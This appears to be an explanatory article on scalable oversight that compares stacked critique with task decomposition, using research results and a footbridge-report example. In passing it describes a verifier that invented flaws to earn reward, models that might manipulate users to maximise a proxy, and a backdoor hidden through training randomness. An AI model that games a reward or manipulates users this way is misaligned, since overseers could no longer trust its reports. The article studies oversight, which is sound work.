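# Vertical stacking versus horizontal decomposition as strategies for amplifying oversight

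## What are the two ways to help a weak judge check strong work?

Scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, is the part of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably evaluate alone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the idea to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, which framed the problem as making effective use of limited human oversight in training. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) instead emphasize that the systems to be supervised may outperform people at most of what a task requires. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) uses "amplified oversight" to mean the usual remedy, having AI assist the human evaluators.

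The judge is the person, or sometimes the trusted model, whose verdict finally counts. A judge has limited time and skill, and there are two broad ways to help. *Vertical stacking* adds layers of evaluation, each of which assesses the output of the layer below. For example, one critic examines the work, another examines the first critic's criticism, and the judge makes the final ruling. *Horizontal decomposition* splits the work, or the evaluation of it, into subtasks that workers handle separately, and then combines the results. These are descriptive labels, not established terms, and most real proposals contain some of each.

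These methods are not yet established engineering practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier AI lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cautions that common techniques, such as giving overseers more computation or having capable models debate, might not scale to superhuman systems.

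### Why human feedback runs out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual way to teach a language model a task that has no automatic score. People compare pairs of outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict which output they would prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce outputs the reward model rates highly. If people cannot tell a sound output from an unsound one, the reward model learns whatever other criteria they used to choose.

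For many tasks, people can't tell whether the work is good. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes some tasks as "beyond human scale", meaning that one person can neither do them nor take in enough of the material to judge an attempt. Its examples include making economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) adds tasks that are hard to judge for other reasons. Machine code is too technical for most people, and the effects of introducing a gene into an ecosystem appear late. Waiting for the outcome can work in principle, but Christiano and colleagues note that data on the long-term health of a transit system comes with a ten-year delay. Developers tend to use a short-term proxy instead, such as user-reported satisfaction,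 and a model that maximises this proxy may manipulate the users who report it.

Training makes judges' mistakes less likely to average out, because it reduces the errors that reviewers notice and penalize but not the ones they miss. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the surviving errors are therefore concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They worry most about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People can judge some fuzzy tasks well. For example, they reliably label pictures of buses, even though nobody can specify exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus. They are less reliable at judging how much an experiment on one model reveals about a different model.

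As for what reviewers miss, *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating language-model answers leaned heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, and that fluent, well-referenced prose could hide factual errors. (Its evaluators also reported overwhelming cognitive load, which may have influenced the results. Then again, overload is the normal condition of anyone checking work that is too big for them.)

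### Why checking is often easier than producing

The case for optimism starts from the assumption, which Leike and colleagues make explicit, that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the correct behaviour. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, give the example of a person who can recognise a backflip without knowing how to make a robot do one. They compare this gap to the one in complexity theory between problems that a computer can solve quickly and problems whose solutions it can check quickly.

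Jan Leike later collected evidence for the premise in an essay on OpenAI's research strategy, *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. Spectators, for example, can see who is winning a match they could never play in. He also gives figures for academic review, which is a harder test. Writing a paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS takes more than a thousand hours and four reviews take perhaps twelve hours in total, yet reviewing committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. That is better than chance, but by less than it seems, because two committees choosing at random would agree on 62.5% of papers at a conference that accepts one in four. Two committees can also agree and be wrong, since the same polished mistake can mislead both.

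The premise also has clear exceptions. Answering a yes-or-no question is no harder than grading the answer, although Leike and colleagues reply that grading becomes easier again once the user also demands an explanation. It is very hard to tell whether a file is an encrypted picture of a dog, though making such a file is easy. The exceptions that matter more for oversight involve a hostile author. Leike's essay describes a backdoor that someone could plant in a model just by controlling the randomness used in training. A reviewer who has never heard of the trick will miss it when reading the training code. If reviewers can't safely run code before approving it, rewriting it from scratch could be less work than finding what is hidden in it.

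Oversight schemes also apply the premise that evaluating is easier than generating to the help a judge receives. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to point out flaws in answers, on the assumption that judging the assistance is simpler than judging the original work. For example, confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike argues that if evaluating is easier than generating, then the assistant that helps with evaluation also has an easier job, which makes the assistant easier to evaluate, and so on. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, reach the same conclusion by treating a critique as another generated output, so that critiquing a critique should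 be easier than writing the original critique.

All of that supports stacking. Decomposition depends on the premise much less, at least in the form known as factored cognition, where workers solve a problem through many small, mostly independent subtasks and each sees little of the whole. Leike's essay makes this point in passing. Factored cognition needs a piece to be easier than the whole, whether the worker is solving the piece or checking it.

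### One report, one hour

Suppose an AI system has written a 100-page technical report concluding that a proposed footbridge will carry its rated load. The judge, an engineer who does not specialize in bridges, has one hour to decide whether the report is sound. That leaves 36 seconds a page to read all of it.

In the stacked version, an AI critic reads the whole report and points out the worst flaw it can find. It says that page 61 takes its wind load from a table meant for sheltered sites, but the bridge crosses an open estuary. A second critic replies that the objection fails because page 64 multiplies the figure by an exposure factor. The judge reads both pages, confirms that the factor is there and is the one for open water, and rejects the objection. The judge has read two pages and two short notes, and still has most of the hour. If the judge can't tell which factor is right, another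 critic can challenge the second critic's defence.

If the objection stands, the judge has seen for itself that the report has a serious flaw. If the objection fails, the judge knows only that this particular objection was bad. To conclude that the report is sound, the judge must also believe that a critic this capable, trying this hard, would have found a fatal flaw if there were one, because the judge has no other evidence about the remaining 98 pages.

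In the decomposed version, a hundred checkers (people, or copies of a model) each take one page, see little else, and judge whether that page is sound. Each page is a *leaf*, a subtask at the bottom of the decomposition, small enough for someone to do or check directly. Somebody then has to combine the hundred verdicts on pages into one verdict on the report, a step called *recombination*. The obvious rule is to call the report sound if every page passes.

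Approving the design whenever every page passes would miss errors that span pages. For example, page 12 might specify one grade of steel while page 80 calculates the strength of the deck using a stronger grade. Each page is fine alone, so both pass. Checking every pair of pages would catch the mismatch, but it would take 4,950 checks and still miss any error that takes three pages to see. It is better to divide the work by question, such as whether the loads are right, whether the strength calculation uses the specified materials, and whether the bridge could fail in a way nobody considered. Christiano and colleagues divide the comparison of two transit designs like this, first into usefulness, cost and risks, and then into narrower questions such as how common delays will be. Combining the answers then takes more than counting passes, because someone has to weigh low cost against reliability,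 which requires value judgements as well as facts.

### What each structure assumes

Stacking depends on a critic being able to point to specific flaws, and some faults are too spread out for that. A report can be slightly too optimistic in forty places, none of them worth an objection, and reach a badly wrong conclusion. Irving and colleagues saw this difficulty in debate, where two models argue opposing sides before a judge. Many judgements depend on several lines of evidence together, but a debate explores only one. Their partial answer is to let one side summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the considerations simply add up, but they were unsure about cases where they don't.

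The critic must also be able to put the flaw into words. Saunders and colleagues compared models' ability to tell good answers from bad with their ability to write critiques, and found no clear sign that the gap narrowed as models grew. They took this to mean that even large models may detect flaws that they don't articulate.

Stacking also needs the dispute to get easier to judge at higher layers. Wen and colleagues offer two analogies. A manager can evaluate subordinates' assessments without going through every detail, and someone assessing a critique of a long proof already has the key steps marked out. Their experiments tested the claim with human and AI critics. Irving and colleagues, who originally stated the idea, were more cautious. They started from the worry that a flaw might itself be too hard to judge, so someone would need to point out flaws in that flaw, and so on. On their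 account, the exchange only has to end at something the judge can settle, and no single layer has to be easier than the one below it.

Decomposition requires pieces that people can judge separately. Bowkis and colleagues expect some subtasks to stay fuzzy however finely a task is divided, but they consider decomposition useful as long as each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole. They say it is an open question whether this holds for the safety research they have in mind. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, likewise left open how far natural tasks can be decomposed. *AGISF Week 4*, a course summary on the forum LessWrong, raises the objection that some tasks are intrinsically serial. Christiano and colleagues partly answered this by noting that copies of a model can run one after another. This solves the scheduling problem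 but does not help with a step that makes sense only to someone who has followed all the steps before it.

The remaining requirement is a sound way to recombine the pieces, which first requires that the list of pieces be complete. Leike and colleagues warn that if the evaluation leaves out one aspect of the outcome, the model may push that aspect in an arbitrary direction during training. The recombination must also account for pieces that are likely to be wrong together. If twenty pages of the bridge report rely on the same soil survey, their passes are not independent evidence that the report is right. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing protocols do not handle this kind of correlation satisfactorily.

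### Depth-first and breadth-first

Wen and colleagues describe recursive critique as depth-first search and task decomposition as breadth-first search. The case for the bridge can be seen as a tree, with the conclusion at the top, supporting claims below it, and calculations and data below those. A depth-first search follows one branch to the bottom before trying another, while a breadth-first search covers every branch at one level before going lower. They call critique depth-first because it can settle the overall task without solving all the subproblems.

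If every claim rests on three others and the tree goes five levels below the conclusion, a judge who follows one path checks five claims, while a judge who checks the whole tree has 243 at the bottom level alone. The first judge avoids the extra work by trusting whoever chose the path.

The analogy is a little loose. A standard depth-first search backs up and tries the next branch, eventually covering the whole tree if it finds nothing, while the judge in the stacked version goes down one branch and stops. The directions can also be confusing. Putting one critic on top of another goes up the stack but down the tree, because each new exchange concerns a smaller detail of the argument.

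### Where the known schemes fall

Researchers also sort these proposals in other ways. Bowman and colleagues put self-critique, amplification and recursive reward modelling in one family and debate in another. *AGISF Week 4* separates task decomposition from adversarial techniques. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) looks at where the burden of evaluation falls and calls it premature to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and step-by-step supervision for agents in production. The table below sorts five schemes by what they stack and what they split.

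| Scheme | What it stacks | What it splits | What the judge does with the 100-page report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique, and critique of critique | Critics on the answer, then critics on critics | Nothing | Rules on one named flaw |
| Recursive reward modelling | Each trained assistant helps people evaluate its successor | The evaluation, aspect by aspect | Grades the report with assistants' findings on its calculations, sources and clarity |
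| Iterated amplification | No evaluators; each round of training builds on the model from the round before | The question, into subquestions | Puts subquestions to copies of a model and combines the answers |
| Recursive summarization | Very little; people rate summaries at each level | The text, into passages and then groups of summaries | Works from a summary of summaries |
| Debate | Each turn answers the turn before | The argument, though the debaters pursue only one part of it | Rules on the last point in dispute |

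Iterated amplification and recursive summarization are the closest to pure decomposition. In iterated amplification, a person answers a question by delegating subquestions to copies of the current model, a new version of the model learns to imitate the combined result, and the cycle repeats. For recursive summarization, Wu and colleagues had a model summarize short passages of a book and then summarize the summaries.

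Recursive reward modelling combines the two strategies. Leike and colleagues imagine training a model to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would be too much work for a person, so assistants trained earlier summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose, and a person grades the novel with that help. The assistants form a layer beneath the person, and they divide the evaluation into aspects. In the same proposal, one agent suggests how to divide the evaluation and another criticises the division for what it omits, which puts a small stack on top of the decomposition.

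Debate is harder to classify because it resembles both strategies. It is like stacking in that each speaker attacks what the other has just said. But it is also related to amplification, which Irving and colleagues were trying to understand better when they found debate. A debater who contests one step of the wind calculation relies on the calculation having separate steps.

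## How does critique of critique work, and does each layer get easier?

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, turns training from human feedback into a chain. People first train an agent on a task simple enough to grade unaided. That agent then helps them grade a second agent on a harder task, the second helps them grade a third, and so on. The help might be a summary, background facts, an interpretation of the new agent's internal workings, or the answer to a side question that comes up during grading.

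Leike and colleagues class the scheme as a form of iterated amplification, with reward modelling in place of imitation. It differs from the usual form, in which the helpers solve parts of the task themselves. In an example Jan Leike has used to explain the difference, one agent proposes a plan, and a helper that did none of the planning names its largest weakness. A person decides whether the weakness is real and how serious it is, then grades the plan accordingly. In the simplest version, the planner earns reward if the plan passes and the helper if it fails, so the exchange looks a lot like a very short debate.

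Leike and colleagues also imagine training an agent to run experiments and write a research paper, with a reviewing agent to check that the experiments were done correctly and that the text matches the results. They compare this arrangement to a company in which each manager only has to evaluate the people directly below. The user can give feedback at every level, from the newest employee to the chief executive.

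For the chain to work, each helper's task has to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to grade. As the chain gets longer, the person does a smaller share of the evaluation and leaves more of the detail to agents that are already partly trusted. Leike and colleagues left open whether a helper's small mistakes would grow into larger ones in the next agent. They also suggested that all the agents could be copies of one model, but a critic would then probably share many blind spots with the agent whose work it reviews.

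### One layer of critique

Saunders and colleagues ran an early test of a single layer in 2022, with models far weaker than today's. Labellers read a passage of up to about 3,000 words and an answer to a request such as "Summarize the story's setting," then tried to write as many different criticisms of the answer as they could. In the assisted condition, they also saw up to eight model-written criticisms and could adopt any of them with a click.

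Assisted labellers found about 50% more flaws than unassisted labellers. On answers written by the model, unassisted labellers found something to criticize 54% of the time and assisted labellers 78% of the time. With assistance, the average rating of those answers fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

Finding more flaws isn't necessarily an improvement, because a labeller who sees eight complaints may accept some bad ones. To check for this, the researchers had some labellers write misleading answers, each with a subtle, deliberate flaw, and record the flaw. Other labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% of the time without it. The labellers who planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones, so the help didn't make invalid criticisms much more common.

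Even with help, people missed more than half of the planted flaws. They could also do the task well alone, in about ten minutes, and the help didn't make them faster. Saunders and colleagues called their results a proof of concept and left critics of critics for future work.

### Detecting a flaw and naming it

The same experiments produced the evidence mentioned earlier that models may detect flaws they don't put into words. Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question, then chose between them in two ways. In the first, they asked the model how likely each answer was to contain a flaw and kept the one with the lower probability. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged how valid and severe each critique was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less damaging critique.

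On summaries, the model's direct estimate picked better answers than the critiques did, and the difference stayed about the same as models grew. The results on artificial tasks were mixed. The estimate also won on a logic puzzle, but critiques won on addition and on multiple-choice reading questions. (Critiques had some unfair help there, since a program that knew the truth checked them.)

Part of this gap may come from guesses about who wrote an answer rather than from unspoken flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognise a particular labeller's writing style and guess that this labeller's answers tend to be worse. The guess would often be right, but it gives a judge nothing to check. Whatever remains of the gap without such guesses is worrying, because if judges penalise only the flaws that a critic can explain, training will favour answers whose flaws the critic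 can't explain.

Saunders and colleagues also tested critiques without a human judge. They gave a model pairs of honest and misleading answers and had it write several critiques of each. A score trained on human judgements of whether critiques were helpful selected the best critique of each answer, and the answer with the more convincing critique was judged worse. Accuracy rose with the number of critiques but levelled off below what the model achieved by estimating directly whether each answer was flawed. They concluded that a simple two-step debate would probably work less well on this task than ordinary training from human feedback.

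Saunders and colleagues suspected that the score rewarded nitpicking. In one of their published samples, a critique pointing out that "principals" should be "principles" scored 0.73 for helpfulness, and the human labeller agreed that it was helpful. The correction is fair, but it has no bearing on whether the answer is misleading. They expected critiques to do better on harder tasks, where people's direct judgements are wrong in consistent ways and not just careless.

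### The protocol for higher layers

Wen and colleagues tested further layers directly. Their protocol works on questions with a known correct answer:

1. Two people, or two runs of a model, answer the question separately and explain their reasoning.
2. A critic reads both answers, compares them, and gives a verdict on what the correct answer is. Another critic does the same.
3. A second-order critic reads the two answers and the two critiques, then gives a verdict on the original question.
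4. A third-order critic reads all of this plus two second-order critiques, and gives a verdict in turn.

Any critic can reject both of the answers or critiques it compares and propose something else, which a judge in a standard debate can't do.

Every layer therefore answers the original question again. The experiment measures whether that answer is correct, not whether the critic judged the critiques correctly. A third-order critic also starts with six pieces of other people's work, and might do better simply from having that much to read, even if judging a critique were no easier than writing one.

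Wen and colleagues used two kinds of voting to separate these explanations. The first holds total effort equal. If every answer and every critique takes one unit of effort, a first-order critique takes three units in total (two answers and the critique itself), a second-order critique five, and a third-order critique seven. Five units could instead go to five independent answers and a majority vote, or to two answers and three critics who vote. The second, "naive voting", takes the majority among the verdicts already in front of the critic without any new analysis, so a critic who can't beat it has added nothing beyond a count of those verdicts.

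### People judging people

Wen and colleagues gave 32 people with bachelor's degrees five kinds of multiple-choice exam question, 64 of each kind. The table shows the percentage correct at each stage and the best result from voting with the same effort as a second-order critique.

| Task | Single answer | Critique | Critique of critique | Best equal-effort vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
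| School maths | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

Accuracy rose at every layer on every task. Wen and colleagues added a third-order critique on two of the tasks, which raised accuracy to 94% on maths and 67% on English reading.

The gains are much smaller in the last column. Compared with the best vote that took equal effort, critique of critique gained 0 to 4 percentage points, and third-order critiques gained about 4 points in English and under 3 in maths. With 64 questions, each is worth about 1.6 points, so even the largest gain amounts to fewer than three questions. As a rough guide to the noise, a score near 90% on a test this short has a standard error of almost four points.

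The critics' own reasoning added something. In maths, naive voting at the second-order stage reached 81%, about nine points below the score of people who read the same material and thought about it.

There is also some evidence that the work got easier. Confidence generally rose from layer to layer. In Chinese reading, people spent 18 minutes on an answer, 14 on a critique and 10 on a critique of critiques, although they had more to read each time. But in maths, the time stayed at around 15 minutes at every layer.

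The equal-effort comparison counts all the work at the lower layers against the stack, even though an AI system would do that work with little human effort and the scarce resource in oversight is the judge's time. A judge who reaches the same accuracy in 10 minutes instead of 14 has saved time, even if a vote would have been as accurate for the same total effort. A fairer test for oversight would have AI systems write everything except the final judgement.

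### People judging AI systems

Wen and colleagues ran that test too. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, answered harder maths and English questions and criticized their own work. The researchers removed questions that a model always or never got right. The table gives people's accuracy when they worked alone and when they judged two AI outputs from each layer of the stack.

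| Questions and model | Alone | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging second-order critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7B | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Maths, 72B | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7B | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72B | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from seeing the AI's answers at all. In three of the four settings, people did worse as third-order critics than as second-order critics. In the fourth, they did worse as second-order critics than as first-order critics. These drops are small enough to be noise, but no setting shows the steady rise that the hypothesis predicts.

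The results are more encouraging for human involvement in general. In ten of twelve comparisons, people were more accurate than the AI outputs they had just read, by up to 8.6 points, on questions where the AI outperformed unaided people. Wen and colleagues don't report an equal-effort majority vote among the model's own answers for these tests, so it is hard to say how well it would have done.

Ease is also a poor guide to accuracy. On the English questions with the smaller model, people were very slightly more confident at the top layer than at the one below, but they were right less often. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people supervised an AI-written critique of a paper, and all four found this easier than writing a full review. Their ratings were also closer together than usual, possibly because they had all read the same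 detailed critique and it pulled them towards a borderline score.

### Models judging themselves

When Wen and colleagues used models for every layer, stacking rarely improved on the model's first answer. They prompted a range of models, with no special training, to answer a question, critique the answer and then critique the critique. The few gains were modest. On competition maths questions that were difficult for Qwen2.5 14B, accuracy rose from 31.7% to 34.6%, 35.2% and 35.9% over three layers of critique. On difficult questions about common misconceptions, Google's Gemma2 9B improved from 25% to 40% with one critique, then fell to 35% with the second-order critique.

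The critic's accuracy depended heavily on whether the answers it had read were right. When both were right, Qwen2.5 14B gave the right verdict 98.4% of the time. When only one was right, it did so 55.5% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. When both were wrong, it recovered the right answer 1.1% of the time. The two layers above did little better when both of their inputs were wrong, at 1.6% and 1.3%. Gemma2 recovered the right answer from two wrong ones 13.6% of the time at first, but only 2.7% of the time by the third layer.

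A critic like this repeats what its inputs agree on. It adds little when they disagree, which is when a judge most needs help, and almost nothing when they share a mistake. Shared mistakes were likely because the same model wrote the answers and the critiques. Judging was easier when people evaluated other people's work, because 32 annotators with different educations don't all accept the same wrong answer.

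### Right verdict, wrong reason

So far, a critic has counted as successful if its verdict is correct. In a stack, its reason also matters, because the next layer has to check it. Suppose the footbridge is unsafe because page 80 of the report assumes stronger steel than page 12 specifies, but the critic rejects the report because of the wind load. The verdict is correct, but the judge checks the wind load, finds nothing wrong with it, and approves the bridge.

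*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models reject flawed work for the right reason. Its datasets contain correct and flawed solutions in fields from surgery to programming, with experts' notes on the flaws. One test directly involves critique of critique. A model reads a programming problem, a proposed program, and an argument about whether the program is correct, then says whether the argument holds up and what is wrong with it. The best model was very good at deciding whether an argument had reached the right conclusion, and it identified the fault in flawed arguments 77% of the time.

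The researchers then selected arguments that reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the fault 40% of the time, and human experts 26%. The test itself may explain some of the difficulty, because the experts agreed with one another so rarely that a few arguments may have no single agreed fault. Still, both people and models seem to check an argument less carefully once it reaches the conclusion they expect, but a critic of critics has to check such arguments more carefully.

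Newer models still have this problem. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 888 university-level proofs written by models, in which experts marked any errors. GPT-5.5, on its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73% of the invalid proofs. It rejected only 55% with an explanation that matched the experts' analysis, so about a quarter of its correct rejections rested on a wrong or incomplete reason. Across the eleven models and settings tested, requiring a matching explanation lowered the rejection rate by an average of 12 percentage points. Some models accepted most proofs, whether valid or not. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38% of the invalid ones.

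Kong and colleagues' results also cast some doubt on the idea that checking is easier than producing. GPT-5.5 made relatively few reasoning errors in its own proofs, yet two thirds of the invalid proofs it accepted contained such errors. Across models, skill at writing proofs correlated strongly with skill at rejecting invalid ones (0.78) but only weakly with overall accuracy as a checker (0.21), partly because the strongest prover rejected too many valid proofs.

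The same thing happens outside mathematics. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, gave 19 models pairs of responses that human experts had already compared, and checked how many of the experts' reasons each model reproduced. Even the best models matched only about 40% of them. In one example, a user asked for advertisements of under 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and its smaller sibling o3-mini both preferred the better response. o3 noticed that the other response broke the limit, while o3-mini praised the winner for its emojis and for having a heading that promised to stay under 100 characters. (A model can miss an expert's reason and still have a good one of its own, so 40% probably understates how often the models reasoned well.)

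A judge can't assume that a bad explanation will look bad. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports a test in which people read AI judges' explanations for wrong verdicts and tried to infer the verdict from the explanation alone. They inferred the judge's wrong verdict from 87% of the explanations and the correct verdict from 2%, so most of the explanations argued coherently for the wrong conclusion. *Judging the Justification* (2026) describes two explanations that support the same correct verdict, although one endorses an incorrect unit conversion. Both scored almost perfectly on whether their analysis supported their verdict. Only checks on whether the claims were true and whether they covered the decisive error distinguished the two explanations.

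### Training a critic of critics

The models in Wen and colleagues' experiments were not trained to judge critiques. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* because they had found a loophole in how an ordinary critic is trained.

The critic, called a verifier, reads a proof, lists its problems and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians had scored a set of proofs on the same scale, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score came to theirs. The reward did not depend on the list of problems, so a verifier could correctly give a bad proof a 0, invent a flaw to justify the score and still earn full reward.

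To close the loophole, mathematicians graded the verifier's analyses, asking whether the problems it listed were real and whether they justified the score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these grades. Shao and colleagues then retrained the verifier with a reward that multiplies three terms, one for using the right format, one for the accuracy of the score and one for the meta-verifier's grade:

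$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

Because the terms multiply, a verifier that gives an accurate score but invents problems to justify it now gets little or no reward. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The gain in quality may be overstated, since the meta-verifier that measured it also supplied the training reward.

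In this case, the extra layer improved the reasons without changing the verdicts. Other experiments suggest that it can improve verdicts too. Kong and colleagues trained one verifier to give correct verdicts and another to give correct verdicts with sound reasons. On 94 held-out proofs, the verifier trained on reasons rejected 72% of the invalid proofs, compared with 67% for the other, and was no worse at accepting valid ones. Wang and colleagues trained a judge with a reward for its verdict multiplied by a reward for matching human reasons. The share of human reasons that the judge reproduced rose from 25% to 37%, whereas training on verdicts alone had made it fall. Accuracy also improved by 3 points on one standard test of AI judges and 7 on another.

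All three groups relied on people who could already judge the work. Shao and colleagues' mathematicians graded the analyses by hand. Kong and colleagues gave their meta-verifier the experts' notes, which is why it could agree with experts 97% of the time, and Wang and colleagues scored their judge against human-written reasons. These results show that models can learn to give better reasons on tasks that experts can check, but not that a second layer works on tasks that experts can't check.

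Some researchers have tried to use less expert labour. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a strong model revises its answer using a weaker model's critique, and the critique is added to the training data only if the revised answer is correct and the critique was relevant to the change. This filters out useless critiques without anyone reading them, but it requires a known correct answer. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a model reviews another model's step-by-step check of a maths solution and is told to look for steps where the label is right but the explanation is wrong.

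Running more critiques doesn't necessarily produce better answers. Training the model in *Critique-Coder* (2025) to critique code made it better at programming. But when it wrote ten solutions to each problem, critiqued each one 64 times and kept the solution with the most approvals, its results didn't improve.

Shao and colleagues went furthest in replacing people. They found that checking a reported problem was easier than finding one from scratch, and that models learned to do it from fewer examples. Wen and colleagues set out to test this claim, whereas Shao and colleagues observed it in practice, without a controlled comparison. They relied on it to label new proofs automatically. The verifier analyses each proof several times, and whenever an analysis reports a problem, several runs of the meta-verifier vote on whether the problem is real. If the votes confirm enough of the analyses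 that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no reported problem is confirmed, the proof gets full marks. Unclear cases are sent to a mathematician or discarded.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labelling, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with mathematicians grading the proofs.

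This procedure is better at catching flaws the verifier invents than flaws it misses. The meta-verifier can examine an invented flaw as a specific claim and has a good chance of rejecting it. But if the verifier misses a real flaw every time it checks a proof, the meta-verifier has nothing to examine, and the proof goes into the training data as correct.

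## How does splitting a task into subtasks work?

A critic of critics can only examine flaws that somebody has reported. With decomposition, workers go through the parts of a task whether or not anyone suspects a flaw, but somebody has to ask the right questions about those parts.

In the simplest version, a worker who receives a question either answers it or decomposes it by asking subquestions and waiting for the answers. Each subquestion goes to a different worker, who has the same choice. The questions form a tree whose leaves are the questions a worker can answer at once, and the answers are passed back up the tree.

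Suppose the question is whether the footbridge report calculates the strength of the deck with the steel that it specifies. Nobody may read more than one page. The tree might look like this, with answers in italics:

- Does the strength calculation use the steel that the report specifies? *No, it uses a stronger grade.*
  - Which grade does the report specify for the deck? *Grade 275.*
    - Which page lists the materials? *Page 12.*
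    - Which grade does page 12 give for the deck? *Grade 275.*
  - Which grade does the strength calculation use? *Grade 355.*
    - Which page calculates the strength of the deck? *Page 80.*
    - Which grade does page 80 use? *Grade 355.*

Each of the four workers at the bottom reads one page, which for two of them is the table of contents. The other three workers read no pages, and the one at the top only compares two numbers. None of them has to understand bridges, but somebody had to think of asking about steel for the task to be split this way.

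Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought, a research non-profit, described a fuller version in a 2018 talk, *Factored Cognition*. Each worker gets a workspace with one question, a scratchpad, a short time limit (15 minutes, for example) and a budget to divide among subquestions. Workers can't paste a whole book into a question, so they pass pointers, which are references that the next worker can open a little at a time. "Page 12" in the tree above is a pointer. Because workers share nothing else, whatever they know about the problem has to appear in a workspace. The workspaces therefore record the reasoning in short steps, which a model can learn to imitate.

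### Training a model to replace the tree

A tree of people is far too slow for everyday use. Iterated amplification trains a model to give directly the answer that a tree would have produced. Christiano and colleagues call the model $X$ and the human expert $H$, and write $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the expert working with several copies of the model. Training repeats three steps:

1. $H$ receives a question $Q$ and asks a subquestion, which a copy of $X$ answers. After a fixed number of subquestions, $H$ combines the answers into an answer $A$.
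2. $X$ trains on many such pairs of $Q$ and $A$, and so learns to predict $A$ without the subquestions.
3. $H$ starts again with the improved $X$.

At first $X$ answers at random, so $H$ gets no useful help and can only answer easy questions. $X$ learns those answers. $H$ can then break slightly harder questions into easy ones that $X$ can answer. $X$ learns the answers to the harder questions too, and the range of questions it can answer grows.

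If $H$ always asks three subquestions and $X$ copies perfectly, the model can do the work of one person after the first round. After the second it can do the work of four, a person with three helpers. After the third it can do the work of 13 people, and after the fifth 121, although $H$ still does only one person's work in each round. Answering thousands of questions would still take too much of $H$'s time, so Christiano and colleagues trained another model to imitate how $H$ chooses subquestions and combines answers. This imitator then produced the training data for $X$.

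The finished model $X$ doesn't contain the tree of subtasks. Christiano and colleagues note that it may solve the task in a completely different way, perhaps by treating the problem as a whole. They count this as an advantage, because solving the pieces of a problem separately can be very inefficient. For an overseer it is a drawback, because people approved the steps that produced the training answers, but the model may reach similar answers by steps that nobody approved. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant that tries to address this, in which the expert and copies of the model also inspect the model at intervals during training.

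Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five small computational tasks. One resembles following a trail through 64 numbered boxes, each of which contains the number of a box to open next. To find where 40 steps lead, $H$ asks where 20 steps lead and then where another 20 lead from there. In symbols, if $\sigma$ is the rule that leads from one box to the next,

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))$$

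Other tasks don't divide so neatly. To find the shortest route through a network, $H$ asks for the first stop. To answer that, $H$ asks the current model the same question, compares its suggestion with an alternative, and keeps whichever stop is closer to the destination. The subquestion is no smaller than the question it helps answer, but the answer improves a little each time.

The model learned all five tasks. It took modestly more training steps than a model trained on the correct answers, and about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to decompose a question, whereas the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. In these tests, however, $H$ was a short program written by people who already knew how to divide each task. The results show that the loop can be stable without anyone supplying the final answers. As Christiano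 and colleagues say, the results give no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

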